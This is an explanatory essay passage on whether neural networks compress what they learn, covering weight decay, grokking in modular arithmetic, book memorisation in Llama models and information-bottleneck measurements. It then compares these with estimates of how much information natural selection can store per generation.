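Weight decay shrinks every parameter at each step, so only parameters that keep improving the predictions stay large. With a step size of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a parameter loses 0.1 percent of its value per step. If it does nothing to lower the loss, it falls to about 37 percent of its starting value after 1,000 steps.

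However, weight decay penalises large numbers, and a small number can hold almost as much information as a large one. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) treat a parameter's capacity as the logarithm of the ratio of its range to its precision. A parameter that can take any value from 0 to 1 in steps of a thousandth holds about 10 bits, and halving its range removes only one. In their experiments, networks trained with weight decay kept detail in the fine digits. Weight decay may also work against superposition. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, strong weight decay made the network drop its rarer features instead of packing them in.

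Noise during training limits how precisely a network can store its parameters. Each batch of text gives a slightly different gradient, so the parameters jitter. Only solutions that tolerate some error in the parameters last, and a parameter that tolerates error takes fewer bits to write down. DeMoss and colleagues strengthened this effect by adding random noise to every parameter during training, which prevents the network from storing anything finer than the noise. The size of the effect from ordinary batch noise is less clear, and attempts to measure compression inside networks during training have given conflicting results.

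### A memorised table gives way to a rule

The clearest example of a network moving to a smaller solution is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, starts to get new ones right. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied grokking in small transformers that learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 + 50, the answer is 37. The main network's training set contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

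A table of those roughly 3,830 answers, at 6.8 bits each, takes about 26,000 bits. The network had roughly 225,000 parameters, so even at Song and Ye's low estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter, it had room for nearly seven such tables. A lack of room therefore can't explain what happened next.

The network memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, while it still failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. By then it was using a rule. It placed each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and added two numbers by adding their angles. Its score for each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* was approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

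cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Every term reaches its maximum when *c* is the correct remainder. The network used five values of *k*, which act like five clocks running at different speeds. The loss rose sharply when the experimenters removed any one of these frequencies from the output, and fell by 70 percent when they kept only these five.

The change was less sudden than it looked. Nanda and colleagues tested half-trained networks on the five frequencies alone and found that the rule started to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400, before accuracy on unseen pairs had visibly improved. Weight decay then removed what was left of the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped.

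The networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Batch noise wasn't necessary, since networks grokked even when each step used the whole training set. This counts against Beren Millidge's earlier suggestion that noise moves a network randomly among settings that fit the training data equally well until it reaches one that implements the rule.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) explains why weight decay favours the rule. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, but the rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Above some critical number of examples, the rule needs smaller weights than memorisation does. If so, a network that has already learned the rule should lose it when training continues on fewer examples than the critical number, and experiments confirmed this. Near the critical number, some networks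 learned to generalise only partly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, still explains grokking this way.

DeMoss and colleagues tested whether the new solution was smaller. They simplified a network's parameters as far as they could without changing its loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result into a file. On arithmetic tasks of this kind, the file grew while the network memorised, then shrank as the network began to generalise. Without regularisation, the file stayed large and the network never generalised. The number of parameters was the same throughout, so a network can become much more compact without a shortage of parameters.

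Modular addition is an unusually favourable case, because one short rule covers every example and the network was trained on each example thousands of times. Human text has many regularities, but it also contains facts that no rule predicts, such as dates of birth, and the shortest description of those is a table.

### Spare room and memorised books

Adding parameters makes memorising easier. Song and Ye trained transformers of many sizes on modular division. The smallest couldn't learn it, somewhat larger ones generalised straight away, and still larger ones memorised the training examples first. Even networks with ample room to store all the training examples learned the rule without memorising first, as long as they could learn it faster than they could memorise an equal amount of random data.

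Spare capacity makes memorising much faster, which is why the larger networks memorised first. By the formula that Song and Ye fitted to their results, a network takes about 3,100 passes to memorise random data that fill half of its capacity, and about 37 to memorise data that fill a tenth.

Language models show a similar effect of size. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured how much of *The Great Gatsby* one could extract word for word from three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The rate was 1.21 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model, 2.46 percent for the 13-billion and 20.91 percent for the 70-billion. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and the model reproduced nearly all of the rest. *Extracting memorized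 pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that for some books, recent Llama models had memorised ten times more than the researchers' worst-case estimates.

Memorising a book can be consistent with good compression. *Alice* has around 35,000 tokens, and at 3 bits each it takes about 100,000 bits to store. Fewer than 30,000 of a model's 70 billion parameters can hold that much. If the book appears hundreds of times in the training data, storing it once saves nearly 100,000 bits at every later appearance, so an ideal compressor would store it too. Ma and colleagues found that models reproduced popular books best, probably because the training data contained more copies of them. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on enough text without duplicates, the networks completed training passages no more often than passages outside the training data. Still,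 the sharp rise in memorisation between the small and large Llama 2 models shows that a network with more capacity stores more text verbatim.

In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues tested how full language models are after pretraining. They trained two networks of 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computation, and the other on 17,000. They then taught both more Spanish while penalising changes to their existing predictions. The network trained on less data improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the other could improve only by losing some of its English, which suggests that it was close to full.

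The second premise holds for networks like that one, which are small for the amount of text they learn from. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version, at about 210 tokens per parameter, falls between the two cases. Patel's 2026 estimates for frontier models imply anything from a few tokens per parameter to perhaps a hundred. Many of the largest models couldn't store all their training text, but if small networks are any guide, they probably don't come close to using their full capacity either. Any compactness they have is then more likely to come from weight decay, other biases of training, and the fact that most passages appear too rarely for a network to memorise them.

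## Measurements of compression inside trained language models

The experiments on capacity and grokking measured how much a network stores in its parameters. The second premise is about the network's representations, the patterns of activity it produces while reading a text. A model with billions of parameters can still have compact representations, because it may drop most of the detail of a sentence before predicting the next word. Several groups have measured how compact these representations are in full-size language models.

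### What a representation keeps of its input

This kind of compression is lossy: it discards information needed to rebuild the original exactly. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Princeton researcher Henry Conklin compares it to an MP3 file, which leaves out sounds that people can't hear. A language model can likewise leave out whatever doesn't help it predict the text that follows. Conklin expects this to help with unfamiliar inputs, because without the irrelevant differences, inputs that play the same role in prediction have similar representations. A new input's representation is then close to those of inputs the model already handles well.

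The information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and two colleagues published in 2000, puts numbers on what to keep. Call the input *X*, the representation *Z* and the output *Y*. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Z*) is the number of bits by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the input, and *I*(*Y*;*Z*) is the same for the output. The best representation minimises

*I*(*X*;*Z*) − β × *I*(*Y*;*Z*)

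where β sets how much a bit about the output is worth compared with the cost of a bit about the input.

Suppose the input is one of eight equally likely nouns, four singular and four plural, and the output is whether the next word is "is" or "are". A representation that identifies the exact noun keeps 3 bits about the input and 1 bit about the output. A representation that records only whether the noun is singular or plural keeps 1 bit about each, and predicts the verb just as well. One that records whether the noun has an even number of letters might keep 1 bit about the input and nothing about the output. No representation can hold more bits about the verb than about the noun, because its information about the verb comes only from the noun.

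In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky predicted that networks learn in two phases, first gaining information about the output and then shedding irrelevant information about the input. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks two years later. Andrew Saxe and colleagues objected in 2019 that the second phase could result from the particular function a network's units apply to their inputs. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks could generalise without the second phase. Compression is hard to measure partly because a network without noise turns almost every distinct input into a distinct list of numbers, so strictly speaking it loses very little information. Researchers see compression only when they treat similar lists as the same, and the result depends on how coarsely they group them.

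### Expansion and compression in OLMo2

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in language models. They mainly used OLMo2, an open family of models whose developers release copies saved during training. They ran 10,000 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, through these copies.

Their estimator first scales the representation of each token to length 1, so that it becomes a point on a high-dimensional sphere and only its direction matters. It then picks 100 random reference points on the sphere and divides each representation among them, giving larger shares to closer points. The average shares over all tokens form a probability distribution, and its entropy *H*(*Z*) measures how widely the representations spread. The estimator repeats this for each input separately, for example for every occurrence of "cat", and compares the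 results:

*I*(*X*;*Z*) = *H*(*Z*) − Σ *P*(*x*) *H*(*Z* | *X* = *x*)

If the representations of every "cat" point in nearly the same direction, their entropy is low and they contain a lot of information about the token. Grouping the representations by the text that follows gives *I*(*Y*;*Z*) in the same way. The final figures are averages over all layers.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the current token and information about the output both rose early in training. Around the time the loss began to level off, information about the current token started to fall while information about the output held steady. The 32-billion-parameter model also expanded and then compressed. When Conklin and colleagues grouped by three or four tokens instead of one, both quantities fell in the second phase. They suspect that one is hard to compress without the other because longer stretches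 of text look much the same whether they come before or after a given point.

The 1-billion-parameter model expanded but then failed to compress. Its ratio of output to input information fluctuated and slowly got worse. Compared with the larger models, more of the information in its representations was about the current token and less was about context. This counts against a simple version of the second premise, under which the smallest model should compress the most. Conklin and colleagues suggest instead that a network needs a certain number of parameters before it can compress data of a given complexity.

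Size alone can't explain their results for other families, though. Dividing each model's training tokens by its parameters puts them in a clearer order.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 210 | Compressing |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 570 | Compressing |
| OLMo2, 1 billion | 4,000 | Little or no compression |
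| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 6,500 | Little or no compression |

Among these models, compression appears only in the middle of the range of training text per parameter. Perhaps a network trained on little text per parameter doesn't yet have to compress, while one trained on a great deal has too few parameters to compute which details it can safely drop. This is a guess based on five models from three families, whose training text also differs.

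### How much the estimates can support

These measurements use inputs of at most four tokens, because longer sequences are too rare in 10,000 samples to average over. The models had up to 512 tokens of context, so the measurements don't directly show whether a representation keeps or discards information from an earlier paragraph.

The estimator is also coarse. A distribution over 100 reference points has at most 6.6 bits of entropy, but identifying one token among 100,000 takes nearly 17 bits. The highest value for information about the current token in any finished model was about 1 bit. Halving the number of reference points changed the values but not the pattern, so the figures are better for comparing models than for counting the bits in them.

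The claim that models approach "optimal" compression is less well supported than the claim that they compress. Conklin and colleagues treat a representation as optimal when *I*(*Y*;*Z*) equals *I*(*X*;*Z*), which is a straight line on a graph of the two. They acknowledge that the true limit is generally lower, but they couldn't compute it for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. In the example of the eight nouns, suppose that writers make the verb agree with the noun only 90 percent of the time. A representation that records only whether the noun is singular or plural still keeps 1 bit about the noun, but that bit now provides only 0.53 bits about the verb. The ratio of verb information to noun information is therefore 0.53, even though the representation keeps nothing irrelevant to the verb, and no representation could have a ratio above 0.64. A model's distance from the line therefore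 partly reflects how unpredictable language is.

The line is a strict limit if all of a representation's information about the output comes from *X*. In these measurements, *X* is at most four tokens but the representation can draw on hundreds, so the limit isn't strict. Some of the four-token estimates fall on the wrong side of the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to noise. They also find that finished models from several families end up close together near the line, but this doesn't show that the models are close to the best possible compression.

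They also compared 47 open models on six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. The ratio of information about the output to information about the input, *I*(*Y*;*Z*)/*I*(*X*;*Z*), calculated for single tokens, had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average score, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation in the models' ranks. Models that kept less information about the input also tended to score better (−0.38), while the amount of information about the output had no clear relationship with the score (0.08).

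Conklin and colleagues also estimated how much information the models' representations contained about which of two answers people had preferred. This measurement predicted benchmark scores better than the compression ratio did, with a correlation of 0.76. It also predicted instruction-following, which the compression ratio did not. Across these models, the kind of information a model kept was a better guide to its abilities than how efficiently the model stored it.

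### The changing shape of representations

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured compactness by how many directions a model's representations use. They collected the representations of the last token in about 10,000 texts, found the perpendicular directions along which these varied, and calculated each direction's share *p* of the total variance. The effective rank is

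exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

It is 2 if the variance is split evenly between two directions and about 1.4 if it is split 90 to 10.

In OLMo2 and Pythia models, the loss fell almost steadily during pretraining, but the effective rank of the representations fell, rose and fell again. At first the representations collapsed onto a few directions and the models produced repetitive text. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold, while the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. When the representations contracted again, this match stopped improving and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose sharply. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the contraction. *Logic Before Language* (2026) found a broadly similar pattern in its own pretraining runs. Its networks also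 developed more compact representations if they were trained on formal logic before ordinary language.

The contraction doesn't mean that a model's knowledge is concentrated in a few directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on SciQ dropped from 84 to 23 percent, no better than guessing. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85 percent.

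Contraction does not always bring broader ability either. Li and colleagues found that a model's representations contracted further during a later stage of training that rewards answers a program can check. The model then solved more problems from a mathematics contest when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. It had become more reliable but less varied in its answers.

The two ways of measuring compression can give different results for the same model. Li and colleagues report the three phases in Pythia models of all sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, whereas Conklin and colleagues found the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia still expanding late in training. The findings are compatible because "compression during training" refers to at least two different things, and representations can spread over fewer directions while carrying just as much information about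 the current token.

To find the cause of the contraction, Li and colleagues built a small linear model that went through the same phases, then changed its conditions. The contraction disappeared when all tokens were equally common, and also when the representation had as many dimensions as there were tokens. This is good evidence that a bottleneck can produce compact representations, at least in a simple network. But this bottleneck is a shortage of dimensions, which also leads to superposition, rather than a shortage of parameters. Every large language model has far fewer dimensions than tokens in its vocabulary, so this bottleneck would act even on a model with room to memorise its training text.

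### Categories in models and in people

Even if prediction favours compact representations, they might preserve meaning poorly. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this with data from classic psychology experiments in which people rated how well 1,049 items fit 34 categories. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. They took the representations of these words from more than 40 models and grouped them with k-means, a standard clustering method.

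The groups matched the human categories fairly well. Agreement averaged about 0.55 in each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models matched human judgments much less well within categories. For most models, the similarity between an item's representation and its category's representation correlated below 0.2 with people's ratings of how typical the item was.

To compare how models and people trade compactness against meaning, Shani and colleagues used a score in which lower is better:

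complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the information, in bits, that an item's group provides about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its group. If 16 items are all in one group, complexity is 0 bits but distortion is high. If each item has its own group, complexity is 4 bits and distortion is zero. Four equal groups have a complexity of 2 bits and intermediate distortion. The models' groups scored better than the human categories for every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, whereas people keep less efficient categories that support flexible reasoning.

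Much of that gap probably comes from the method. K-means chooses groups that make distortion small, and distortion is one of the two terms in the score. People didn't form categories such as birds and furniture to minimise distances between a neural network's vectors, so those categories were almost certain to score worse. The weak match with typicality is better evidence of a real difference, since it doesn't depend on how k-means forms its groups.

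Some of their other results count against treating compactness as a sign of understanding. Among 13 models, the compactness score did not correlate significantly with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (*r* = −0.20, *p* = 0.51). Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the model with the worst compactness score, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, had the best MMLU result. Representations were also more compact in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian than in English, especially in small models. Shani and colleagues think this is because the models were trained on less text in those languages, in which case a representation may sometimes be compact just because the model has learned little.

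Next-token prediction didn't have an advantage in forming human-like categories either. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters that learned by filling in missing words, matched or beat next-token predictors a hundred times its size, with an agreement of 0.60.

### Compressing text and scoring well on tests

Other research has tested whether models that compress text better are also more capable. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress web pages, code and mathematics papers that were too recent to be in most training data. The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the scores to within about 3 percentage points. They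 called this relationship "a universal principle".

The correlation between compression and test scores was much weaker when the compressed text didn't match the subject of the test, for instance when mathematics scores were compared with the compression of general web pages. The study left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because they had probably seen some of the test questions during training. It also included only models that had not been fine-tuned.

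Later work has narrowed the claim further. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the original coding comparison with newer models and their published scores, and found no clear relationship. Some models were losing marks for badly formatted answers, so the researchers briefly trained each model on format and tested it on a wider range of languages and tasks. They then found a strong correlation (−0.956) between compression and the logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself. On this curve, saving the same number of bits raises a strong model's score more than a weak one's. They think the earlier straight line was one end of the curve.

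Scores on individual tasks are less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes to the set-up could change the trend completely.

One reason is that multiple-choice tests depend only on which answer a model ranks first, while the loss depends on the probabilities themselves. If a change to the model halves the probability of every option, each option takes one more bit to encode, but the model still picks the same answer. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) makes this point about models whose parameters engineers have compressed to save memory. In those models, the correlation between a loss-based measure and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on one benchmark to 0.20 on another.

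None of these correlations shows that compression causes ability. Huang and colleagues found, in effect, that models with a lower loss also tend to do better on tests. That supports next-token prediction as a training method, but a low loss doesn't show that a model is compact inside.

The models also differ in many other ways, such as the amount of training text, the amount of computation and how well the data were filtered, all of which can affect the loss, test scores and representations. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the choice of training data determines how a model's loss on one kind of text relates to its loss on other text and tasks, while model size, tokenizer and architecture have little effect. Conklin and colleagues accounted for the number of parameters in their comparison of 47 models, but not for the training data.

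A proper test would train networks on the same text to the same loss, but make some more compact than others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of work on scaling, gives some reason to expect little difference in their capabilities. It concludes that models trained on the same data to the same loss have equal capabilities, even when their architectures differ. If that holds generally, compactness can help a network only by helping it reach a lower loss. The closest work to such a test so far is on grokking, in which networks trained without regularisation neither became compact nor generalised. But weight decay might have caused compactness and generalisation separately.

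## How much information natural selection can store per generation

The third premise is that gradient descent supplies far more guidance than natural selection does, so testing it requires an estimate for natural selection. Estimates published since 1961 range from a small fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of information and assumptions about how genes combine.

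### Selection and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E*:

new probability of *H* = old probability of *H* × *P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E*)

Here *P*(*E* | *H*), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The replicator equation, a basic model of natural selection, has the same form. For each type *i* in a population,

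new share of *i* = old share of *i* × fitness of *i* / mean fitness

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched the two term by term.

| Bayes' rule | Natural selection |
|---|---|
| Probability of each hypothesis before the evidence | Share of each type in this generation |
| Likelihood of the evidence under the hypothesis | Fitness of the type |
| Overall probability of the evidence | Mean fitness of the population |
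| Probability of each hypothesis after the evidence | Share of each type in the next generation |

Suppose type A makes up 25 percent of a population and leaves three offspring each, while type B makes up 75 percent and leaves one. Mean fitness is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, so A's share rises to 0.25 × 3/1.5, or 50 percent. Someone who gave a hypothesis a 25 percent chance would also end up at 50 percent after seeing evidence three times as likely if the hypothesis was true as if it was false. Only relative fitness matters, because doubling everyone's offspring would leave the shares unchanged.

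The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the population has moved. It is the average number of bits per individual that one would waste by encoding the new population with a code designed for the old one:

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) ≈ 0.21 bits

The replicator equation only changes the shares of types that already exist, just as Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis from zero. New types come from mutation or recombination (the reshuffling of parents' genes in sexual reproduction). The equation leaves out both, as well as drift.

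As Buckman noted, selection also follows a gradient. With two types, the share *p* of type A changes at the rate

*p*(1 − *p*) × (fitness of A − fitness of B)

The difference in fitness is the ordinary gradient of mean fitness. Multiplying it by *p*(1 − *p*) gives the natural gradient, which measures the distance between two populations by how easily their samples could be told apart. By this measure, a change in *p* from 1 to 2 percent is larger than a change from 50 to 51 percent. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) shows that selection follows the natural gradient of mean fitness for any number of types. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes selection, Bayesian updating and gradient descent with a single equation, but their shared form doesn't determine how fast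 any of them gains information.

A population learns faster through natural selection when fitness varies more among its types. Baez (2017) states in *Information Geometry (Part 16)* that the variance of a population's fitness is the square of the rate at which it learns. If every type is equally fit, this rate is zero.

### The first speed limits

Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, worked out in 1957 what it costs a population to replace one gene variant with a better one. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post, gives a short derivation. If the better variant has a small advantage *s* and a share *p* of the population, mean fitness falls short of its maximum by about *s*(1 − *p*). The variant's share grows by about *sp*(1 − *p*) per generation. Dividing the shortfall by the growth rate and adding up from the starting share *p₀* to 1 gives

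total cost = ∫ d*p*/*p* = ln(1/*p₀*)

The advantage *s* cancels out. Strong selection costs more per generation but takes fewer generations.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura's 1961 paper *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* converted Haldane's cost of selection into information. Kimura measured the information in an outcome by how improbable it would be by chance. A variant with share *p₀* has probability *p₀* of reaching fixation, a share of 100 percent, by drift alone. Its fixation by selection therefore adds log₂(1/*p₀*) bits, which is 1.44 bits for each unit of Haldane's cost. Kimura estimated a typical cost of 0.199 per generation, or about 0.29 bits. At that rate, higher animals would have gained about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. The calculation assumes that chance plays no part in a variant's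 spread, so the cost per bit is constant.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he first published in 1995. It counts information in the phenotype, the organism's observable traits. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained one bit. Halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit. When each pair has *n* offspring and two survive, selection picks at best one in *n*/2, so Worden's limit is

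log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation

This gives 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for 16. All the species' traits share that total, so any one trait typically gains a small fraction of a bit. Worden extended the limit to sexual reproduction but concedes that the mathematics wasn't rigorous.

### MacKay's case for sex

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different result. His model gives each genome *G* sites, each either good or bad, and defines fitness as the number of good ones. Each generation, the population doubles and the less fit half dies. The population gains at most about one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, but with recombination it can gain a number of bits per generation proportional to √*G*.

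The square root comes from the spread of fitness in the population. If each site has an even chance of being good, the number of good sites varies between individuals with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. The better half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, so removing the worse half raises the mean number of good sites by about 0.4√*G* in one generation. For 10,000 sites, that is a gain of 40. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genes and restores most of the spread, so the next generation can improve by a similar amount. On Worden's figure of 100 million bits for the human genome, the gain could be thousands of bits per generation.

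MacKay's result requires that the effects of the sites add up, that recombination mixes the sites thoroughly, and that the population already contains plenty of good variants.

### Yudkowsky's limit and the replies

Yudkowsky (2007) revived the stricter view in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He argued that selection in mammals eliminates roughly half the possibilities each generation, which gives about one bit of selection pressure for the whole gene pool to share. A mammalian gene pool could then gain at most one bit per generation.

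In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a few selected bits can interact with many random ones, so far more of the genome ends up useful than selection specified. Yudkowsky accepted that the limit didn't apply to the number of DNA letters that change. For example, when a gene is copied and the copy takes on a new function, a few selected changes produce a whole additional working gene.

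Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that stating which half of a population died takes about one bit per individual, not one bit in total. Yudkowsky answered that most of those bits are not reflected in the next generation's gene frequencies. Wei Dai then offered a puzzle that helps explain why MacKay's figure is so high. Alice has to guess the answers to 100 true-or-false questions, and Bob, who has the answer key, can send her one bit. If he sends the answer to one question, her expected score rises from 50 to 50.5. If he instead tells her whether "true" or "false" is more common, and she gives that answer every time, her expected score rises to about 54.

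Good sites in MacKay's model are like correct answers, so their number isn't the number of bits gained. Chris Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), proposed a stricter measure. A prisoner breeds flies in her cell and can choose only which ones reproduce. A friend outside catches one of the descendants and reads its genome. The information that selection can store is the length of the longest message that she can reliably send him this way. If each site independently has its intended value with probability *p*, it holds

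1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

This is zero when *p* is 50 percent and one bit when *p* is 100 percent. In the example with 10,000 sites, the first generation raises *p* from 50 to 50.4 percent, which stores only about half a bit across the whole genome. The rate climbs as the population improves, and once *p* reaches 75 percent, a generation adds about 35 good sites, worth roughly 55 bits. With recombination, selection can therefore exceed the one-bit limit even on the stricter measure, if MacKay's other assumptions hold.

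### Worden's reply to MacKay

In a 2022 reply, Worden calls those assumptions absurd. A protein's function doesn't depend on a simple sum over the letters of its gene, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme is missing. He argues that fitness is at least a product of contributions, so a single zero makes it zero. He also objects that MacKay counts good sites in the genome instead of information in observable traits.

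Worden gives the example of a new organ that requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 percent. Forty bits are far too many to arise at once by chance, so he divides the change into ten stages of 4 bits, each adding 2 percent. About one animal in 16 has any given 4 bits by chance. With a 2 percent advantage, animals that have them need about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, so the species gains about 0.03 bits per generation.

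This figure is low partly because the stages happen one after another. MacKay's gain comes from many sites changing at once, with recombination bringing those changes together in the same animals. Multiplying contributions isn't in itself a problem for MacKay's model, because when the fitter half survives, only the ranking of individuals matters, and a product ranks them in the same order as a sum of logarithms. Worden's objection is much stronger where a change helps only if several others are already present, as may be true of a complex new organ. For traits such as body size, which many genes influence slightly, MacKay's assumption is reasonable.

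### Genetic information as a departure from chance

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a limit that doesn't require fitness to be additive. They imagine running evolution many times with selection and many times without it, keeping mutation, drift and everything else the same. Genetic information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of outcomes:

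*D* = Σ ψ(*u*) log₂(ψ(*u*)/φ(*u*))

Here ψ(*u*) is the probability of outcome *u* with selection, and φ(*u*) is its probability without it. If selection always produces the same letters at *n* sites, and each of the four letters would otherwise be equally likely, those sites contain 2*n* bits. A site where selection only makes one letter slightly more likely contains a small fraction of a bit.

They apply this definition at three levels. The outcome can be the state of the population, meaning the frequency of every genotype (each version of the genome), or the genotype of one randomly chosen individual, or that individual's phenotype. The amounts of information always have the same order:

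population ≥ genotype ≥ phenotype

A genotype is a sample from the population, and a phenotype depends on the genotype plus some noise. Neither step can add information about selection, so a limit at the population level also applies to traits. This answers Worden's complaint that MacKay's measure ignored traits. Both steps can lose information, since selection may change how varied a population is without changing its average genotype, and different genotypes may produce the same phenotype.

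The limit depends on the cost of selection, which measures how unequal individuals' chances of reproducing are:

*C* = Σ *x* *w* log₂ *w*

where *x* is the share of each genotype and *w* is its fitness divided by the mean. In the earlier example with types A and B, the relative fitnesses are 2 and 2/3, and *C* is the same 0.21 bits as before. The information in the population can grow by at most

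*k* × *N* × (mean cost of selection) per generation

where *N* is the number of individuals. For asexual reproduction *k* is 1, and it is 2 when selection affects the choice of both parents.

The factor of *N* appears because each generation consists of *N* separate births. Without selection, each newborn's parent is a random member of the population. Selection makes fitter genotypes more likely to be the parent, which shifts the probabilities for that birth by *C* bits. Divergences add up over independent draws, so the total shift for *N* births is *N* × *C* bits, or twice that if each newborn has two selected parents. The next population depends only on these draws and the mutations and reshuffling that follow, so its probabilities can't diverge further from the case without selection than those of the draws do.

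If half the offspring die, no genotype can have more than twice the mean fitness, and *C* is at most one bit. The older limits were therefore roughly *C* per generation, and the new one is *N* times as high.

### Why populations rarely come near the limit

In a population of 1,000 asexual organisms, the limit for the example of types A and B is about 208 bits in the first generation. But once A has taken over, selection has stored only 2 bits, because A would have taken over by chance a quarter of the time. Strong selection makes A spread far faster than drift would, and most of the bits the limit allows go into that speed rather than into the final outcome, which is all that stays in the genome.

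Hledík and colleagues show that the amount of information stored per unit of cost depends on the strength of selection. Suppose a beneficial variant starts as a single copy in a population of *N* = 100 organisms. If only its carriers reproduce, it takes over in one generation. This stores log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, at a cost of 6.6, which is one bit per unit of cost. If selection improves the variant's odds only slightly, it stores much less in total but up to *N* bits per unit of cost. Kimura and Worden arrived at much stricter limits because they used models without chance, in which selection is in effect always strong.

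To get near the limit, a population has to spread weak selection over many sites. The formula in Fruit of Preterition gives a rough idea of the difference. For a single variant, it puts the capacity of selection at

½ log₂(1 + *N*ₑ × *V*) bits per generation

where *V* is the variance of log fitness and *N*ₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. With an *N*ₑ of 10,000 and a *V* of 0.042, that is about 4 bits. If the same variance is divided equally among 10,000 sites that recombination keeps independent, applying the formula to each site and adding up gives nearly 300 bits. The limit of *N* × *C* is also about 300 here.

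Hledík and colleagues use similar numbers for humans. With an effective population of 10,000, a selection cost of 0.03 and two selected parents, the limit is 600 bits per generation. A million generations could then store 600 million bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity. They think this is unlikely to have happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier adaptations. Beneficial mutations also have to occur before selection can favour them. Because the limit is too high to rule out much, the one-bit figure is better treated as a rough estimate of how fast complex new adaptations evolve than as a mathematical ceiling.

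### The cost of keeping information

Even a population that is no longer improving needs selection, because mutation keeps damaging the information in its genomes. In simulations by Hledík and colleagues, the cost of selection stayed above zero after the amount of stored information levelled off.

Suppose a genome has 100 million sites where any change is harmful, and each site mutates with a probability of 1 in 100 million per generation, roughly the mammalian rate. Each offspring then has one new harmful mutation on average, and about 37 percent have none. If every such mutation were fatal, keeping the genome as it is would require parents to produce 2.7 offspring for each one that survives. With a billion such sites, the average would be ten new mutations, and only one offspring in 22,000 would have none.

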